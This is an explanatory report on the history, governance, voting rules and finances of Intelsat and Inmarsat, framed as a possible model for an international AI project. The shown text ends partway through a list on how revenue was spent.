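# Intelsat and Inmarsat: intergovernmental organizations that sold commercial services, and what they suggest for an international AI project

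## What were Intelsat and Inmarsat, and why did governments create them?

Intelsat and Inmarsat were intergovernmental organizations that owned communications satellites and sold satellite service worldwide on a commercial basis. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, began in 1964 and carried telephone calls and television between continents. Inmarsat, the International Maritime Satellite Organization, dates from 1979 and connected ships at sea. The members of each organization financed it and owned its satellites jointly. Inmarsat's business became a private company in 1999 and Intelsat's in 2001. Few treaty organizations have run a business, but Intelsat did so for 37 years and Inmarsat for 20. Some writers on AI policy have recently returned to them as a possible model for an international AI project.

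### What the satellites did

A communications satellite relays radio signals between ground stations that may be an ocean apart. It receives a signal from one station, strengthens it, shifts it to another frequency and sends it down to the other. The radio waves that can carry many calls at once travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curve blocks them between distant stations, but both stations can reach a satellite that is high enough.

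A satellite in a low or medium orbit passes out of view, so continuous service requires many satellites and ground antennas that can track them. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, 35,780 kilometres above the equator, circles at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it seems to stand still from the ground. In *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, Pelton, a former manager at both organizations, traces the idea of a commercial network in this orbit to a 1945 article by Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke proposed three satellites, one each over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, each covering almost a third of the Earth's surface. The drawback of this orbit is a delay of about a quarter of a second while the signal travels up and back down.

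"Space segment" was the legal term for the part of such a system that countries could own together. It consisted of the satellites and the equipment that tracks and controls them. Intelsat owned only this part. Each country built and owned its ground stations (called earth stations in the treaties), the large antennas that connected the satellites to its telephone network. However, no station could use the satellites until Intelsat's governing committee had approved it.

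That division suited the customers of 1964. In most countries a single body carried all international calls, usually a ministry of posts, telegraphs and telephones, but sometimes a state corporation or a licensed company. Pelton recalls that people regarded all of these as "natural monopolies" because they thought a second network would only duplicate the first and raise costs. In the United States private companies carried international traffic, but one of them, AT&T, handled almost all the international telephone calls that started there. No one else had calls to send in bulk, or the wires to deliver them to subscribers. A satellite operator therefore had few possible buyers, and it sold them circuits wholesale. These buyers had reason to want more circuits, since by Pelton's figures the early transatlantic cables carried some 30 voice circuits, or about 70 with a technique that gave a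 channel to whoever was speaking and cut the other person off.

### Washington commits itself

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first man in April 1961. Two days later, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. A report from Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a Moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, and Kennedy announced both to Congress on 25 May 1961. This account comes from *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI. That September, Kennedy took the satellite proposal to the United Nations General Assembly.

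Communications satellites offered the United States the chance of a quick win because it led in that technology, though it trailed the Soviet Union in rockets. A system that reached poor countries could also extend American influence by bringing American television and goodwill to governments that Washington feared losing to communism.

In the summer of 1960, AT&T had told the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator, that it meant to build its own global satellite system. Its engineers favoured medium-altitude satellites, which were further along in development than geosynchronous ones, and Forethought judges that leaving the job to AT&T would probably have been the fastest way to get an international network. But that network would not have been global, because most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and ground stations that had to track moving satellites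 were expensive for anyone with few calls to make. The State Department did not want a company negotiating with foreign governments on such an important matter, and the military wanted the simple, perhaps portable, ground stations that a geosynchronous system allows. A general dislike of monopoly also counted against AT&T's plan.

Officials agreed more readily on stopping AT&T from owning the system than on who should own it. The State and Justice Departments preferred public ownership, while the Defense Department preferred private ownership because it thought legislation would take too long. In the Senate, Estes Kefauver filibustered for public ownership, and Robert Kerr wanted the telecommunications companies to take the lead. The compromise was the US Congress' *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (1962), which Kennedy signed that August.

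The Act provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a for-profit company with shareholders, and stated that it was not a government agency. But the Act still tied the company to the government. The President appointed three of its 15 directors and supervised its dealings with foreign governments. The Federal Communications Commission regulated its charges and approved the technical design of its satellites, and NASA launched them for a fee.

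The ownership rules let AT&T buy into COMSAT but not run it. Telephone and telegraph carriers elected six directors, and the other shareholders elected six. The carriers together could hold no more than half of the voting shares, and no single carrier could vote for more than three directors. The carriers would also be COMSAT's ordinary customers. COMSAT (1978) dated the company's formation to 1 February 1963. Its first stock sale, in June 1964, raised $200 million, and investors asked for more shares than it had to sell.

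### Intelsat: a few allies first

The Act directed COMSAT to build the system with other countries but did not specify how. According to Forethought, US officials decided within a month to keep the negotiations away from the United Nations and developing countries. They feared that Soviet diplomats would stall talks at the UN. They also wanted each country's voting power to depend on how much it used the system, and expected poorer countries to insist on one vote each. They took opposition from European governments, which had cable and radio networks to protect, most seriously, so they preferred to negotiate with those governments directly.

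The Europeans negotiated as a bloc. They had considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. The United States brought Canada, Japan and Australia into the negotiations as a counterweight. An exploratory meeting took place in Rome in February 1964, and the last round of negotiations was held in Washington that July.

Accounts differ on whose idea a joint organization was. Forethought stresses that the United States chose a shared system under no real pressure from abroad. Pelton remembers US officials expecting COMSAT to sign a series of bilateral deals, until the Europeans insisted on an international body. These accounts can both be right, because the United States had committed itself to a worldwide system without much idea of its legal form, and the Europeans did a good deal to shape that form.

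The result was two interim agreements, which opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964 and took effect the same day. The full text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The preamble begins with the principle, taken from a UN General Assembly resolution, that satellite communications should be open to all nations without discrimination. The drafters adopted this principle without involving the UN itself. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could join.

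An annex listed 19 countries and the percentage of the cost that each would pay, which also set its share in the ownership of the satellites. The United States had 61.0 per cent (Forethought gives 60.1), the United Kingdom 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Vatican City 0.05. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) counts 15 signatures on the first day, 11 of them with immediate legal effect, of which the agreements needed only two to enter into force.

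COMSAT became the system's manager and largest owner. It had ordered the first satellite from Hughes Aircraft before Intelsat existed, and the new partners then paid their shares of what it had already spent. Hughes had built the experimental Syncom satellites for NASA, the second of which showed in 1963 that a geosynchronous relay worked. Intelsat's first satellite launched on 6 April 1965 and soon became known as Early Bird. It could carry 240 voice circuits or one television channel between stations in Maine and Cornwall. Pelton describes it as a cable in the sky because it joined only two points.

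Intelsat could link many stations at once only with a later generation of satellites, Intelsat III, from 1968. By 1969 it covered all three ocean regions, in time for the broadcast of the Moon landing. Forethought presents this as fast, coming eight years after Kennedy's speech to Congress, and it was fast for an international organization. But the partners' own agreement had aimed for basic global coverage in the latter part of 1967.

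The interim agreements quickly gave the United States favourable terms while its technical lead was greatest. In exchange, it promised to negotiate permanent agreements, the "definitive arrangements", in which every member would have a say on general policy. US negotiators expected to lose ground in those talks and tried to delay them for as long as they could. The interim agreements called for a report by January 1969 and new agreements by January 1970. The conference opened in February 1969, but it took three full sessions, with committee work between them, to settle the wording in May 1971. The permanent agreements opened for signature that August and came into force in February 1973. They turned a consortium under an American manager into a permanent organization with its own staff, although COMSAT kept a role in management until 1979.

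### Inmarsat: ships, and the Soviet Union

Intelsat linked large fixed antennas on land, and ships in mid-ocean had no equivalent. Beyond the range of coastal stations, crews relied on shortwave radio, often in Morse code. Because shortwave depends on reflection from the upper atmosphere, which changes with the hour and the season, a call to the ship's owner might wait for hours, and a distress call might reach nobody who could help.

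The first satellite service for merchant ships was American. In 1976 a group of US carriers led by a COMSAT subsidiary launched three Marisat satellites. The US Navy was the main early customer, and commercial shipping used the remaining capacity. By then other governments were already negotiating a system that they would own jointly, at a conference convened by the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, then the UN's maritime agency. Delegates made their last changes to the text at a third session in September 1976, according to the version printed in *International Conference on the Establishment of an International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1976).

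The governments concluded the convention in London on 3 September. The *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1979), published in the United Nations' treaty series, records their reasons for creating Inmarsat. World trade depended heavily on ships, and satellites could improve both distress calls and the routine running of ships. Inmarsat was to serve ships of all nations and act only for peaceful purposes. It was also to operate on "accepted commercial principles", so it had both a lifesaving and a commercial purpose from the start.

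Inmarsat differed from Intelsat most in its membership. The Soviet Union, which had stayed out of Intelsat and sponsored a small rival, Intersputnik, took part in Inmarsat from the beginning. Together with the Byelorussian and Ukrainian republics, which signed separately, it had 11 per cent of the initial investment shares, compared with 17 per cent for the United States and 12 per cent for the United Kingdom. A French Senate report on the treaty also ranked it third among the shareholders. Russian was one of the convention's four official languages.

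The Inmarsat convention could come into force only once states with 95 per cent of those initial shares had joined, and it would lapse if that took more than three years. With the shares as first listed, the Soviet Union, Britain, Norway, Japan or the United States could each have blocked it by staying out, although after two years the states willing to join could take on larger shares. The United States signed without reservation in February 1979, and the Soviet Union deposited its acceptance in March. The convention came into force on 16 July 1979, seven weeks before the deadline, with 28 members. Service began in 1982, at first over leased Marisat capacity. Forethought's timeline gives 1982 as the founding year, but the organization had legally existed since 1979.

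### Parties and Signatories

Each organization was founded on two agreements that opened for signature together. The first was an ordinary treaty between governments that set out the organization's purposes and institutions, and a state that joined it was called a Party. The second dealt with money and operations. Intelsat called it the Special Agreement in 1964 and the Operating Agreement in the permanent version of 1971, according to the definitions in DIPublico's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971). Inmarsat also called its second agreement the Operating Agreement. Each Party could sign this agreement itself or name a telecommunications body, "public or private", to sign in its place. The signer, called the Signatory, put in capital, owned a share and received payments.

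The United States had no telephone ministry to send, and it did not want to send AT&T. The words "public or private" allowed it to send COMSAT instead. The two-level design let each country decide for itself whether telephone service belonged to the state, and send whatever body it had. The 1964 annex therefore listed the British Postmaster General, the West German Bundespost and a Canadian state corporation alongside COMSAT and Kokusai Denshin Denwa, a Japanese company. France, Spain and the Vatican signed as governments. Inmarsat's list was even odder. Bulgaria named its state shipping company, China a marine communication and navigation company in Beijing, and Portugal a firm called Radio Marconi.

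The split between Parties and Signatories also divided responsibility. Under Inmarsat's convention, a Party was not liable for its Signatory's debts to the organization, but it had to give the Signatory suitable guidance and ensure that the Signatory did not violate the Party's own treaty obligations. If the organization expelled a Signatory, the Party had three months to name another, take over the role itself or withdraw. Domestic law, which for COMSAT was the Act of 1962, governed the rest of the relationship between Party and Signatory.

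The split between Parties and Signatories also let governments handle political disputes separately from commercial business. Egypt and Kuwait stated in their Inmarsat membership documents that joining did not mean recognizing Israel, and Israel objected to Egypt's declaration. The Signatories were mostly telephone administrations that already did business with one another, and both treaties left them free to make their own arrangements about traffic and the division of revenue.

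### Dates

The year 2001 can cause confusion because it appears in the legal history of both organizations. Inmarsat's member governments agreed in 1998 to privatize it, and a company took over the business in April 1999. According to LegaCarta's *Convention on the International Mobile Satellite Organization (Inmarsat), As Amended*, the treaty amendments behind that change did not formally come into force until 31 July 2001. Intelsat's business became a private company that same month. A small intergovernmental body, called the residual organization, remained in each case to supervise public obligations.

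| Event | Intelsat | Inmarsat |
|---|---|---|
| Founding agreements open for signature | 20 August 1964 (interim) | 3 September 1976 |
| Founding agreements in force | 20 August 1964 | 16 July 1979 |
| Start of service | 1965, with Early Bird | 1982 |
| Definitive agreements in force | February 1973 | None needed; the first convention was permanent |
| **Business becomes a private company** | **July 2001** | **April 1999** |
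| Residual organization | ITSO | IMSO |

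## Who controlled them?

From 1964 until early 1973 the United States could block any decision at Intelsat, but it needed some allied votes to pass the important ones. The permanent agreements then took away its automatic veto and limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes. Inmarsat limited each member to 25 per cent from the start. In both organizations the countries that used the satellites most had the most votes on how to spend the money, while governments had one vote each on matters that concerned them as states.

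### The interim committee, 1964 to 1973

Intelsat's first governing body was the Interim Communications Satellite Committee. Each Signatory's number of votes equalled its quota, the percentage listed for it in the 1964 annex. Negotiators set the quotas by estimating each country's future use of the system from its international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, and Forethought notes that this raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

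A Signatory needed a quota of at least 1.5 per cent for a seat of its own. Nine of the 19 founders had one: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Canada, Australia, Italy, Japan and Switzerland. The other ten, all European, held 5.7 per cent between them. Any two or more of these ten could share a representative if their combined quotas reached 1.5 per cent.

The 19 quotas add up to 100 per cent only if the American quota is the annex's 61.0 per cent, not Forethought's 60.1. The limit on newcomers also supports the annex's figure. Existing quotas shrank in proportion whenever a country joined, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17 per cent in total, so each founder kept at least 83 per cent of its original quota. The American minimum was therefore 61.0 × 0.83, or 50.6 per cent, which is close to the 50.5 that Forethought reports. If the United States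 had started from 60.1, its minimum would have been 49.9, and it could have lost its majority.

The committee had to try for unanimity. If that failed, it decided ordinary business by a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States, with its majority, could win those votes alone. On fourteen listed matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5. These included the type of satellite, the main budget items, the price of capacity, large contracts, launches, quotas for new members and COMSAT's fee as manager.

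Decisions on these matters required 73.5 votes. The United States had 61, so it needed 12.5 more from its partners. The partners had only 39 votes among them, so they could not reach the total without the United States. They also could not hold a valid meeting without it, because those present had to have at least 8.5 votes more than the largest member had.

Of the 39 votes the United States did not hold, Europe's 15 Signatories had 30.5, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5. With those three countries on its side, the United States had 69.5 votes, four short of the 73.5 it needed, so it also had to win over one of the larger European members or several small ones. Blocking a proposal took more than 26.5 votes, so the Europeans could do it only if nearly all of them voted together. Britain, France and West Germany had 20.6 between them.

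On some questions the European members could only delay a decision. If the committee had not chosen a type of satellite for the first global system within 60 days of a proposal, the required margin fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5. The same applied to the budgets, contracts and launches for that system. The United States could then go ahead with Canada, Australia and Japan over the objections of every European member. The margin did not fall for decisions on prices, new members' quotas or the rules of procedure, so a united Europe could hold those up indefinitely.

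Forethought concludes that the fourteen matters always required some European support. That was true of the original 19 members, but the required margins were fixed numbers of votes, while quotas changed as countries joined. Pakistan, Yemen, Nigeria and Venezuela joined in 1965, and the Philippines followed on 30 November 1966, according to the copy of the *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964) in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library. Expansion made small new members useful allies for both sides. If newcomers had taken up their full 17 per cent, the founding Europeans would have held only about 25 votes, too few to block anything by themselves. The United States could have got the 12.5 extra votes it needed from the newcomers. But Canada, Australia and Japan would have dropped to about 7 votes together, so their support would no longer have been enough for the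 United States after 60 days.

### Four bodies after 1973

The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), replaced the committee with four organs. It separated governments, investors and the body that ran the business from one another.

| Organ | Members | Votes | Ordinary meetings | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
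| Assembly of Parties | All member governments | One each | Every two years | Amend the treaty, confirm the Director General, expel a Party, give opinions on separate systems |
| Meeting of Signatories | All investors | One each | Every year | Make general rules on prices, capacity and earth stations; raise the limit on capital; remove a Signatory |
| Board of Governors | About 20 Governors, plus up to five for regional groups | Weighted by use | At least four a year | Decide on satellites, budgets, contracts and prices |
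| Executive organ | The Director General and staff | None | – | Carry out the Board's policies |

The treaty called the Assembly the "principal organ", but on most subjects the Assembly could only make recommendations. It could discuss Intelsat's general policy and long-term aims, but it could not cancel a satellite contract or set a price, because no organ could interfere with powers that the treaty gave to another. The Board had to consider the Assembly's resolutions and report what it had done about them and why. When the Assembly could make a decision, it needed the votes of two thirds of the Parties present and voting.

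The Meeting of Signatories also had one vote per member, so COMSAT counted for no more there than an investor with the minimum share of 0.05 per cent. A summary table in Forethought gives the Meeting weighted votes, but Article VIII of the 1971 agreement states, "Each Signatory shall have one vote."

This equality had limited effect because the Meeting mostly acted on proposals from the Board. The Meeting adopted general rules on charges when the Board recommended them, and the Board then set the actual charges. The Meeting also voted on raising the ceiling on Intelsat's capital, initially $500 million, but only if the Board asked. The Board could exceed the ceiling by 10 per cent without the Meeting's approval. Small investors could block a larger increase if more than a third of those voting refused, but they could not raise the ceiling without a request from the Board.

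Investment shares also affected amendments. After two thirds of the Assembly had approved an amendment, the Parties still had to accept it formally at home. It succeeded if two thirds of the Parties accepted it, including Parties whose Signatories held two thirds of the investment shares, or if 85 per cent of the Parties accepted it, whatever their shares. It then bound every member, including those that had not accepted it. A country with more than a third of the shares could therefore delay a change it disliked, but nearly all the others together could impose it. The Signatories amended the Operating Agreement themselves, by the same two routes.

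A member that thought an Intelsat organ had exceeded its powers could go to arbitration. The Assembly chose a panel of 11 legal experts, and one of them presided over each three-member tribunal. If the tribunal ruled that the treaties did not authorize a decision, its ruling bound all Parties and Signatories. A member could also leave on three months' notice, though it normally remained liable for its share of commitments that Intelsat had already made.

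### How the Board voted

The Board made most of the important decisions. A Signatory had its own Governor if its investment share reached a minimum that the Meeting set each year. The first minimum was the share of the thirteenth-largest investor. After that, the Meeting moved the threshold up or down the list of investors to keep about 20 Governors. Smaller Signatories could combine their shares to reach the minimum. If they could not, any five or more from the same International Telecommunication Union region could share a seat however little they had invested, with a limit of two such seats per region and five in all.

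A Governor's voting weight, called the voting participation, was based on the Signatory's investment share, which depended on how much the Signatory used the satellites. Only international traffic counted in full toward votes, though some domestic links also counted, such as those between parts of a country separated by the high seas or foreign territory. A country that leased capacity for an ordinary domestic network gained a larger share of Intelsat but no extra votes.

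No Governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total vote. The Board divided any excess equally among the other Governors, which favoured the small ones. If the largest of 21 Governors had a share worth 50 per cent, it would lose 10 points and each of the others would gain half a point. A Governor with 1 per cent would then have 1.5 per cent, half as much again, while one with 10 per cent would have only 10.5 per cent.

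The Board, like the interim committee, had to try for unanimity. If it could not agree, there were two ways to pass a proposal of substance:

- At least four Governors voted for it, and they held at least two thirds of the voting participation.
- All the Governors except three, or more, voted for it, regardless of their weight.

On an imaginary Board of 20 Governors, the second route requires 17 of them. The largest member has 40 per cent of the votes, and the next three have 12, 8 and 7. The other 16 share the remaining 33, or about 2 each.

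| Governors in favour | Number | Votes (per cent) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four largest | 4 | 67 | Passes by weight |
| The three largest | 3 | 60 | Fails |
| All except the largest | 19 | 60 | Passes by number |
| All except the largest and two small members | 17 | 56 | Passes by number |
| All except the largest and three small members | 16 | 54 | Fails |
| The largest and 12 small members | 13 | 65 | Fails |

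The largest member could defeat a proposal if three other Governors joined it, however small their voting shares, but not if only two did. Abstaining or staying away had the same effect as voting against, because both routes to approval counted only votes in favour. The largest member and two allies could not block a proposal by boycotting the meeting either, because all the Governors except three were enough for a quorum.

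Other members can form a blocking group without the largest, but they need four Governors and more than a third of the votes. In the example, the second, third and fourth members have 27 per cent and need four of the small members to get past a third. If the largest member's share fell to 25 per cent, it would need three allies with more than 8.3 per cent between them.

This was a real loss for the United States, which had been able to block any proposal alone on the interim committee. It now had to persuade three other Governors, but the Board had 20 or more, and the three could be those with the smallest voting shares. The new rule therefore mainly protected the other members when the United States had almost no support. Passing a proposal by weighted vote was harder than blocking one, because a member with 40 per cent needed another 26.7 per cent from at least three partners.

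The Governors decided procedural questions by simple majority, with one vote for each Governor present. To prevent disputes over which voting rule applied, the chairman decided whether a question was procedural, but two thirds of the Governors present could overrule the chairman.

### COMSAT as manager

The 1964 agreement named COMSAT as manager of the system, so the committee could not give the job to anyone else. COMSAT drew up the annual programme and budget, recommended which satellites to build, chose the contractors, signed the contracts in its own name and operated the satellites. It was also the American Signatory and the largest owner, with 61 votes on the committee that supervised it, so it voted on the spending it had proposed.

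The partners had some protection against this. According to the UK Foreign Office text, COMSAT had to consult the committee before seeking bids on equipment contracts likely to exceed $500,000, and it needed the committee's approval to place those contracts. The committee also approved the launch programme. COMSAT had to give each representative the information that the job required, and to let technicians from other countries help assess satellite designs, although it had a say in which technicians took part. It could not raise its own fee with its own votes alone, because the fee was one of the fourteen matters.

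The 1971 agreement phased COMSAT out over six years. At first COMSAT carried on under its existing terms, but it now answered to the Board. A Secretary General then took over the accounts, legal work and preparation of meetings, but had no authority to supervise COMSAT and could only observe its major contract negotiations.

COMSAT then worked under a management contract, which covered its costs and paid a fixed annual fee that it had to negotiate with the Board. The treaty required a Director General to take office by the end of 1976, and from then on COMSAT was responsible to the Board through that person. The contract expired in February 1979, six years after the treaty came into force.

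The Board needed the Assembly's confirmation to appoint a Director General, but could dismiss one for cause without the Assembly's consent. Before the Assembly decided how to organize the permanent staff, the Board had to study the options and obtain reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world. The treaty already required the Director General to contract out technical and operational work "to the maximum extent practicable". COMSAT could compete for this work but no longer had a guaranteed role.

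The gradual handover gave the members time to recruit a staff that could run the system. It also meant that for nearly four years after they formally took charge, their chief official could not give orders to the company that operated their satellites.

### Contracts and inventions

Intelsat paid companies to design and build its satellites, so its members cared about whose firms won the orders and who could use what those firms learned.

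Under the 1964 rules, the manager and the committee had to look for the best equipment at the best price. If bids were equal in quality, price and delivery, they had to try to spread the work among member countries in rough proportion to their quotas. They applied the same principle to major subcontracts, as long as it did not undermine the main contractor's responsibility. This tie-breaker gave no country a claim to work that its firms could not do competitively, which may have been less than some European governments had hoped for. With 61 per cent of the quotas, the United States also stood to receive most of the contracts on which bids were tied.

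The 1971 agreement dropped the link to quotas. Intelsat now had to invite open bids worldwide and accept the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If two bids tied, it had to choose the one that would do more for worldwide competition. The Board still had to approve contracts above $500,000. It could waive open bidding for purchases of up to $50,000, emergencies that threatened the satellites, routine administrative needs, and work that only one or very few suppliers could do. The last exception could matter a lot for advanced satellites, but if more than one supplier was capable, each had to get an equal chance to bid.

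Members also had rights to the technology they had paid for. From 1964, contracts normally gave every Signatory, and every firm in its country, free use of inventions that arose directly from the work. This covered only the design, manufacture and operation of satellites and equipment for the joint system, so a firm had to pay to use an invention in an unrelated product. If a contractor had built one of its own earlier inventions into the work, others could use it on reasonable terms where they needed it to exploit the new inventions. Forethought lists "free access to all inventions, technical data and information" among the benefits of membership, which is too broad.

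The rules on disclosing inventions excluded launchers and launching, and the members did not share the cost of developing rockets. The same rockets could carry nuclear warheads, and in the first years the United States was the only member that could put a satellite into orbit for the system. According to Forethought, American arms export controls also made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes.

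In 1971 the members extended free use of contractors' inventions to earth stations that worked with the satellites. For any other purpose, members could use the inventions on fair terms agreed with the owner. But the treaty also narrowed Intelsat's rights to those it needed for the members' common interests, and contractors normally kept ownership of what they invented. A contractor could therefore profit from its inventions elsewhere, while its foreign competitors could use them to bid for Intelsat's next satellite. The Board could make exceptions if insisting on Intelsat's rights would harm the organization.

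### Inmarsat's Council

Inmarsat had a simpler structure than Intelsat, with no separate meeting of investors. Its convention set up an Assembly of all the Parties, a Council, and a Directorate, which was the staff under a Director General. Each government had one vote in the Assembly, which could express views on general policy, as at Intelsat. The Council was responsible for providing the satellites and had to give "due regard" to the Assembly's views.

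Inmarsat's Council had 22 seats. Eighteen went to the Signatories, or groups of Signatories, with the largest investment shares. The Assembly elected the other four regardless of investment, to balance the regions and take account of developing countries. Regional groups at Intelsat had to organize themselves and claim a seat, but at Inmarsat governments chose these representatives. This gave the Assembly, where each country had one vote, some influence over the Council, where votes were weighted. As a compromise, the delegates who drafted the treaty gave Kuwait and Poland identical initial shares of 1.48 per cent, apparently so that neither would lose the last investment seat to the other.

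Each representative's votes equalled the investment share they represented, up to a limit of 25 per cent for any one Signatory. A Signatory above the limit could offer its excess shares to the others. If it chose not to, the votes attached to those shares were divided equally among the other representatives. If it offered the shares and nobody wanted them, it could keep the votes. The limit therefore encouraged large members to sell their excess shares.

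The Council also had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a decision of substance required more than half of the representatives, together holding at least two thirds of the votes. No number of representatives could pass such a decision without that share of the votes.

| | Intelsat's Board | Inmarsat's Council |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | About 20, plus up to five for regional groups | 22, four of them elective |
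| Limit on one member's votes | 40 per cent | 25 per cent, unless others declined its excess shares |
| To pass a proposal | Four Governors with two thirds of the votes, or all Governors except three | A majority of representatives with two thirds of the votes |
| To block one by weight | More than a third of the votes and at least four Governors | More than a third of the votes |

The Intelsat rule guarded against a single dominant member, a danger that hardly existed at Inmarsat in 1979. The United States had started with 17 per cent of the votes and the Soviet Union with 11, far too little for either to veto a proposal alone. Either could find partners to block a proposal, but could not force one through. If a group held more than a third of the votes, however, Inmarsat's other members could not overrule it, no matter how many they were.

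The Council appointed the Director General, subject to confirmation by the Parties. Olof Lundberg, who had run mobile services at the Swedish telephone administration, held the post from 1980 to 1995. Inmarsat so had its own international management two years before it began service, and never went through Intelsat's long transition from management by a national company to management by an international staff.

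### Agreement and delay

Formal votes seem to have been uncommon, at least in the early years. Forethought reports that the interim committee made most of its decisions unanimously, and the rules required members to seek agreement first. The quotas could still give some members more influence than others, because everyone knew them and could work out the result of a vote in advance. A member that was sure to lose had reason to bargain for a concession and then agree, and the United States had reason to offer one when it needed 12.5 votes from the others.

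The rules are better evidence of how quickly Intelsat could act than the record of votes. The 60-day fallback kept disagreement in the interim committee from delaying the first global system for long. After 1973 the Board had to meet at least every few months, and the staff could make smaller purchases without waiting for it. When a member planned a separate system, Intelsat had to give its opinion within six months. The Assembly normally met only every other year, but it could hold a special meeting if necessary to meet that deadline.

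Changes to the treaties were much slower, because governments had to accept them one by one. Under Intelsat's agreement, an amendment lapsed unless enough members had accepted it within 18 months of the Assembly's approval. Inmarsat's governments sometimes took far longer. In January 1989 they adopted amendments that would let Inmarsat serve vehicles on land as well as ships and aircraft, but according to LegaCarta these did not come into force until 26 June 1997. In December 1994 the governments also agreed to change the composition of the Council. LegaCarta's entry, which runs to July 2001, still lists that change as not in force, and by then a private company had been running the satellites for over two years.

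## How did money pass between members, customers and the organization?

The investment shares that gave Signatories their votes on Intelsat's Board also determined who paid for the satellites and who received the proceeds. Each Signatory was both an investor, which put in capital and got it back over time with a return, and a customer, which paid for capacity at the same rate as everyone else. Intelsat adjusted the shares once a year to match each Signatory's share of total use, so a Signatory whose traffic grew fastest had to buy part of the organization from the others.

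The rules are in Articles 4 to 10 of the Operating Agreement of 1971. The English text appears in *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας Λειτουργίας Αναφορικά με το Διεθνή Οργανισμό Τηλεπικοινωνιών διά* (Επίσημη Εφημερίδα της Κυπριακής Δημοκρατίας, 1998), the law by which Cyprus ratified the agreement.

### Investment shares

From 1973, a Signatory's investment share was its measured percentage of all Signatories' use of the satellites. Negotiators had set the earlier quotas in 1964 by forecasting traffic.

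Intelsat measured each Signatory's use in money, dividing the charges the Signatory owed for the previous six months by the number of days on which charges had applied. This daily average allowed a fair comparison between a Signatory that had started four months earlier and one that had used the satellites throughout. Charges that had run for fewer than 90 days did not count. Measuring use in money also meant that Intelsat did not have to decide how many telephone circuits equalled an hour of television, because the Board had already settled that when it set the prices.

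Intelsat reset the shares on 1 March each year and whenever a Signatory joined or left. A member that had just begun to use its first earth station could ask for an extra recalculation after 90 days. The calculation excluded sales to non-members, so the members' shares always added up to 100 per cent. No share could fall below 0.05 per cent, even if the member did not use the satellites.

When shares changed, members whose shares had risen paid those whose shares had fallen, with Intelsat passing the money on. The price was the change in share multiplied by a valuation of the whole organization, which Intelsat took from its accounts:

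**Valuation = original cost of all assets − amortization so far − loans and other debts ± return underpaid or overpaid to members**

Amortization is the gradual writing-off of an asset's cost over its working life. The last term adjusted the valuation for years in which Intelsat had paid its members more or less than the return due to them. Intelsat subtracted any overpayment and added any shortfall, so a member that sold part of its share recovered its part of the shortfall.

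Book value was easy to calculate and hard to dispute, because nobody had to guess what the satellites would sell for. But it left out future earnings. If the business was worth more than its book value, members that were increasing their shares paid too little, at the expense of the others. If it was worth less, they paid too much.

COMSAT often sold part of its share in Intelsat. It held 61.0 per cent in 1964, and COMSAT's *Form 10-K* (1994), its annual report to US investors, shows a drop from 21.8 to 20.2 per cent on 1 March 1994. The report puts the owners' equity in Intelsat at about $1,687 million at the end of 1993. At that value, the 1.6 points COMSAT gave up were worth about $27 million, and the smallest permitted share about $840,000.

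A Signatory whose use required a larger share could ask to take only part of the increase or none of it. Intelsat granted the request only as far as other members volunteered to take larger shares, and the arrangement lasted only until the next annual reset.

### Capital calls, the ceiling and loans

The Board decided how much capital Intelsat needed and when members had to pay it. Each Signatory paid in proportion to its investment share, and owed interest if it paid late. The money went mainly on designing, building and launching satellites. *Decreto 1472 de 2002* (República de Colombia, 2002), in its consolidated text of the treaties, lists three kinds of cost that the members kept out of Intelsat's accounts: taxes on a Signatory's income from Intelsat, the development of rockets (except for adapting them to Intelsat's satellites), and delegates' expenses at meetings. Independent auditors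 checked the accounts every year, and any Signatory could inspect them.

The $500 million capital ceiling limited how much of the members' money could be at stake at one time. Intelsat counted all the capital that members had paid in since 1964, subtracted what it had repaid them, and added what it still owed on contracts for capital projects. For example, if members had paid in $700 million and been repaid $400 million, and Intelsat still owed $150 million on contracts, the total would be $450 million, leaving $50 million for new commitments. Each repayment made room for more commitments, so Intelsat could keep replacing its satellites under the same ceiling as long as the system did not grow much.

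By the end of 1993, the Signatories must have raised the ceiling to several times its original level. According to COMSAT, Intelsat then had the $1,687 million in owners' equity and about $1,725 million in outstanding contractual commitments, which together come to $3.4 billion. Equity is not exactly the same as capital paid in less capital repaid, so the comparison with the ceiling is approximate.

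Intelsat could not borrow its way around the ceiling, because loans counted toward it. The Board could approve overdrafts to cover a temporary shortage of cash, but it could raise a loan only "under exceptional circumstances", and then had to explain its reasons and the terms to the Meeting of Signatories. Because borrowing was restricted and Intelsat had no outside shareholders, nearly all of its capital came from its members, in US dollars or a currency freely convertible into them. A telephone ministry in a country short of foreign currency had to pay its share of each capital call, and that share grew with its traffic.

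If a tribunal ordered Intelsat to pay a claim that its insurance did not fully cover, the Signatories had to pay the rest in proportion to their shares, regardless of the ceiling. A shareholder in an ordinary company, by contrast, can lose only the money already invested. COMSAT told its own shareholders that a Signatory's rights and obligations were "analogous to those of a partner".

### Where the revenue went

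Intelsat had to spend its revenue in a fixed order, as far as the money went:

1. Running costs, meaning operation, maintenance and administration.
2. Any operating funds that the Board thought necessary.
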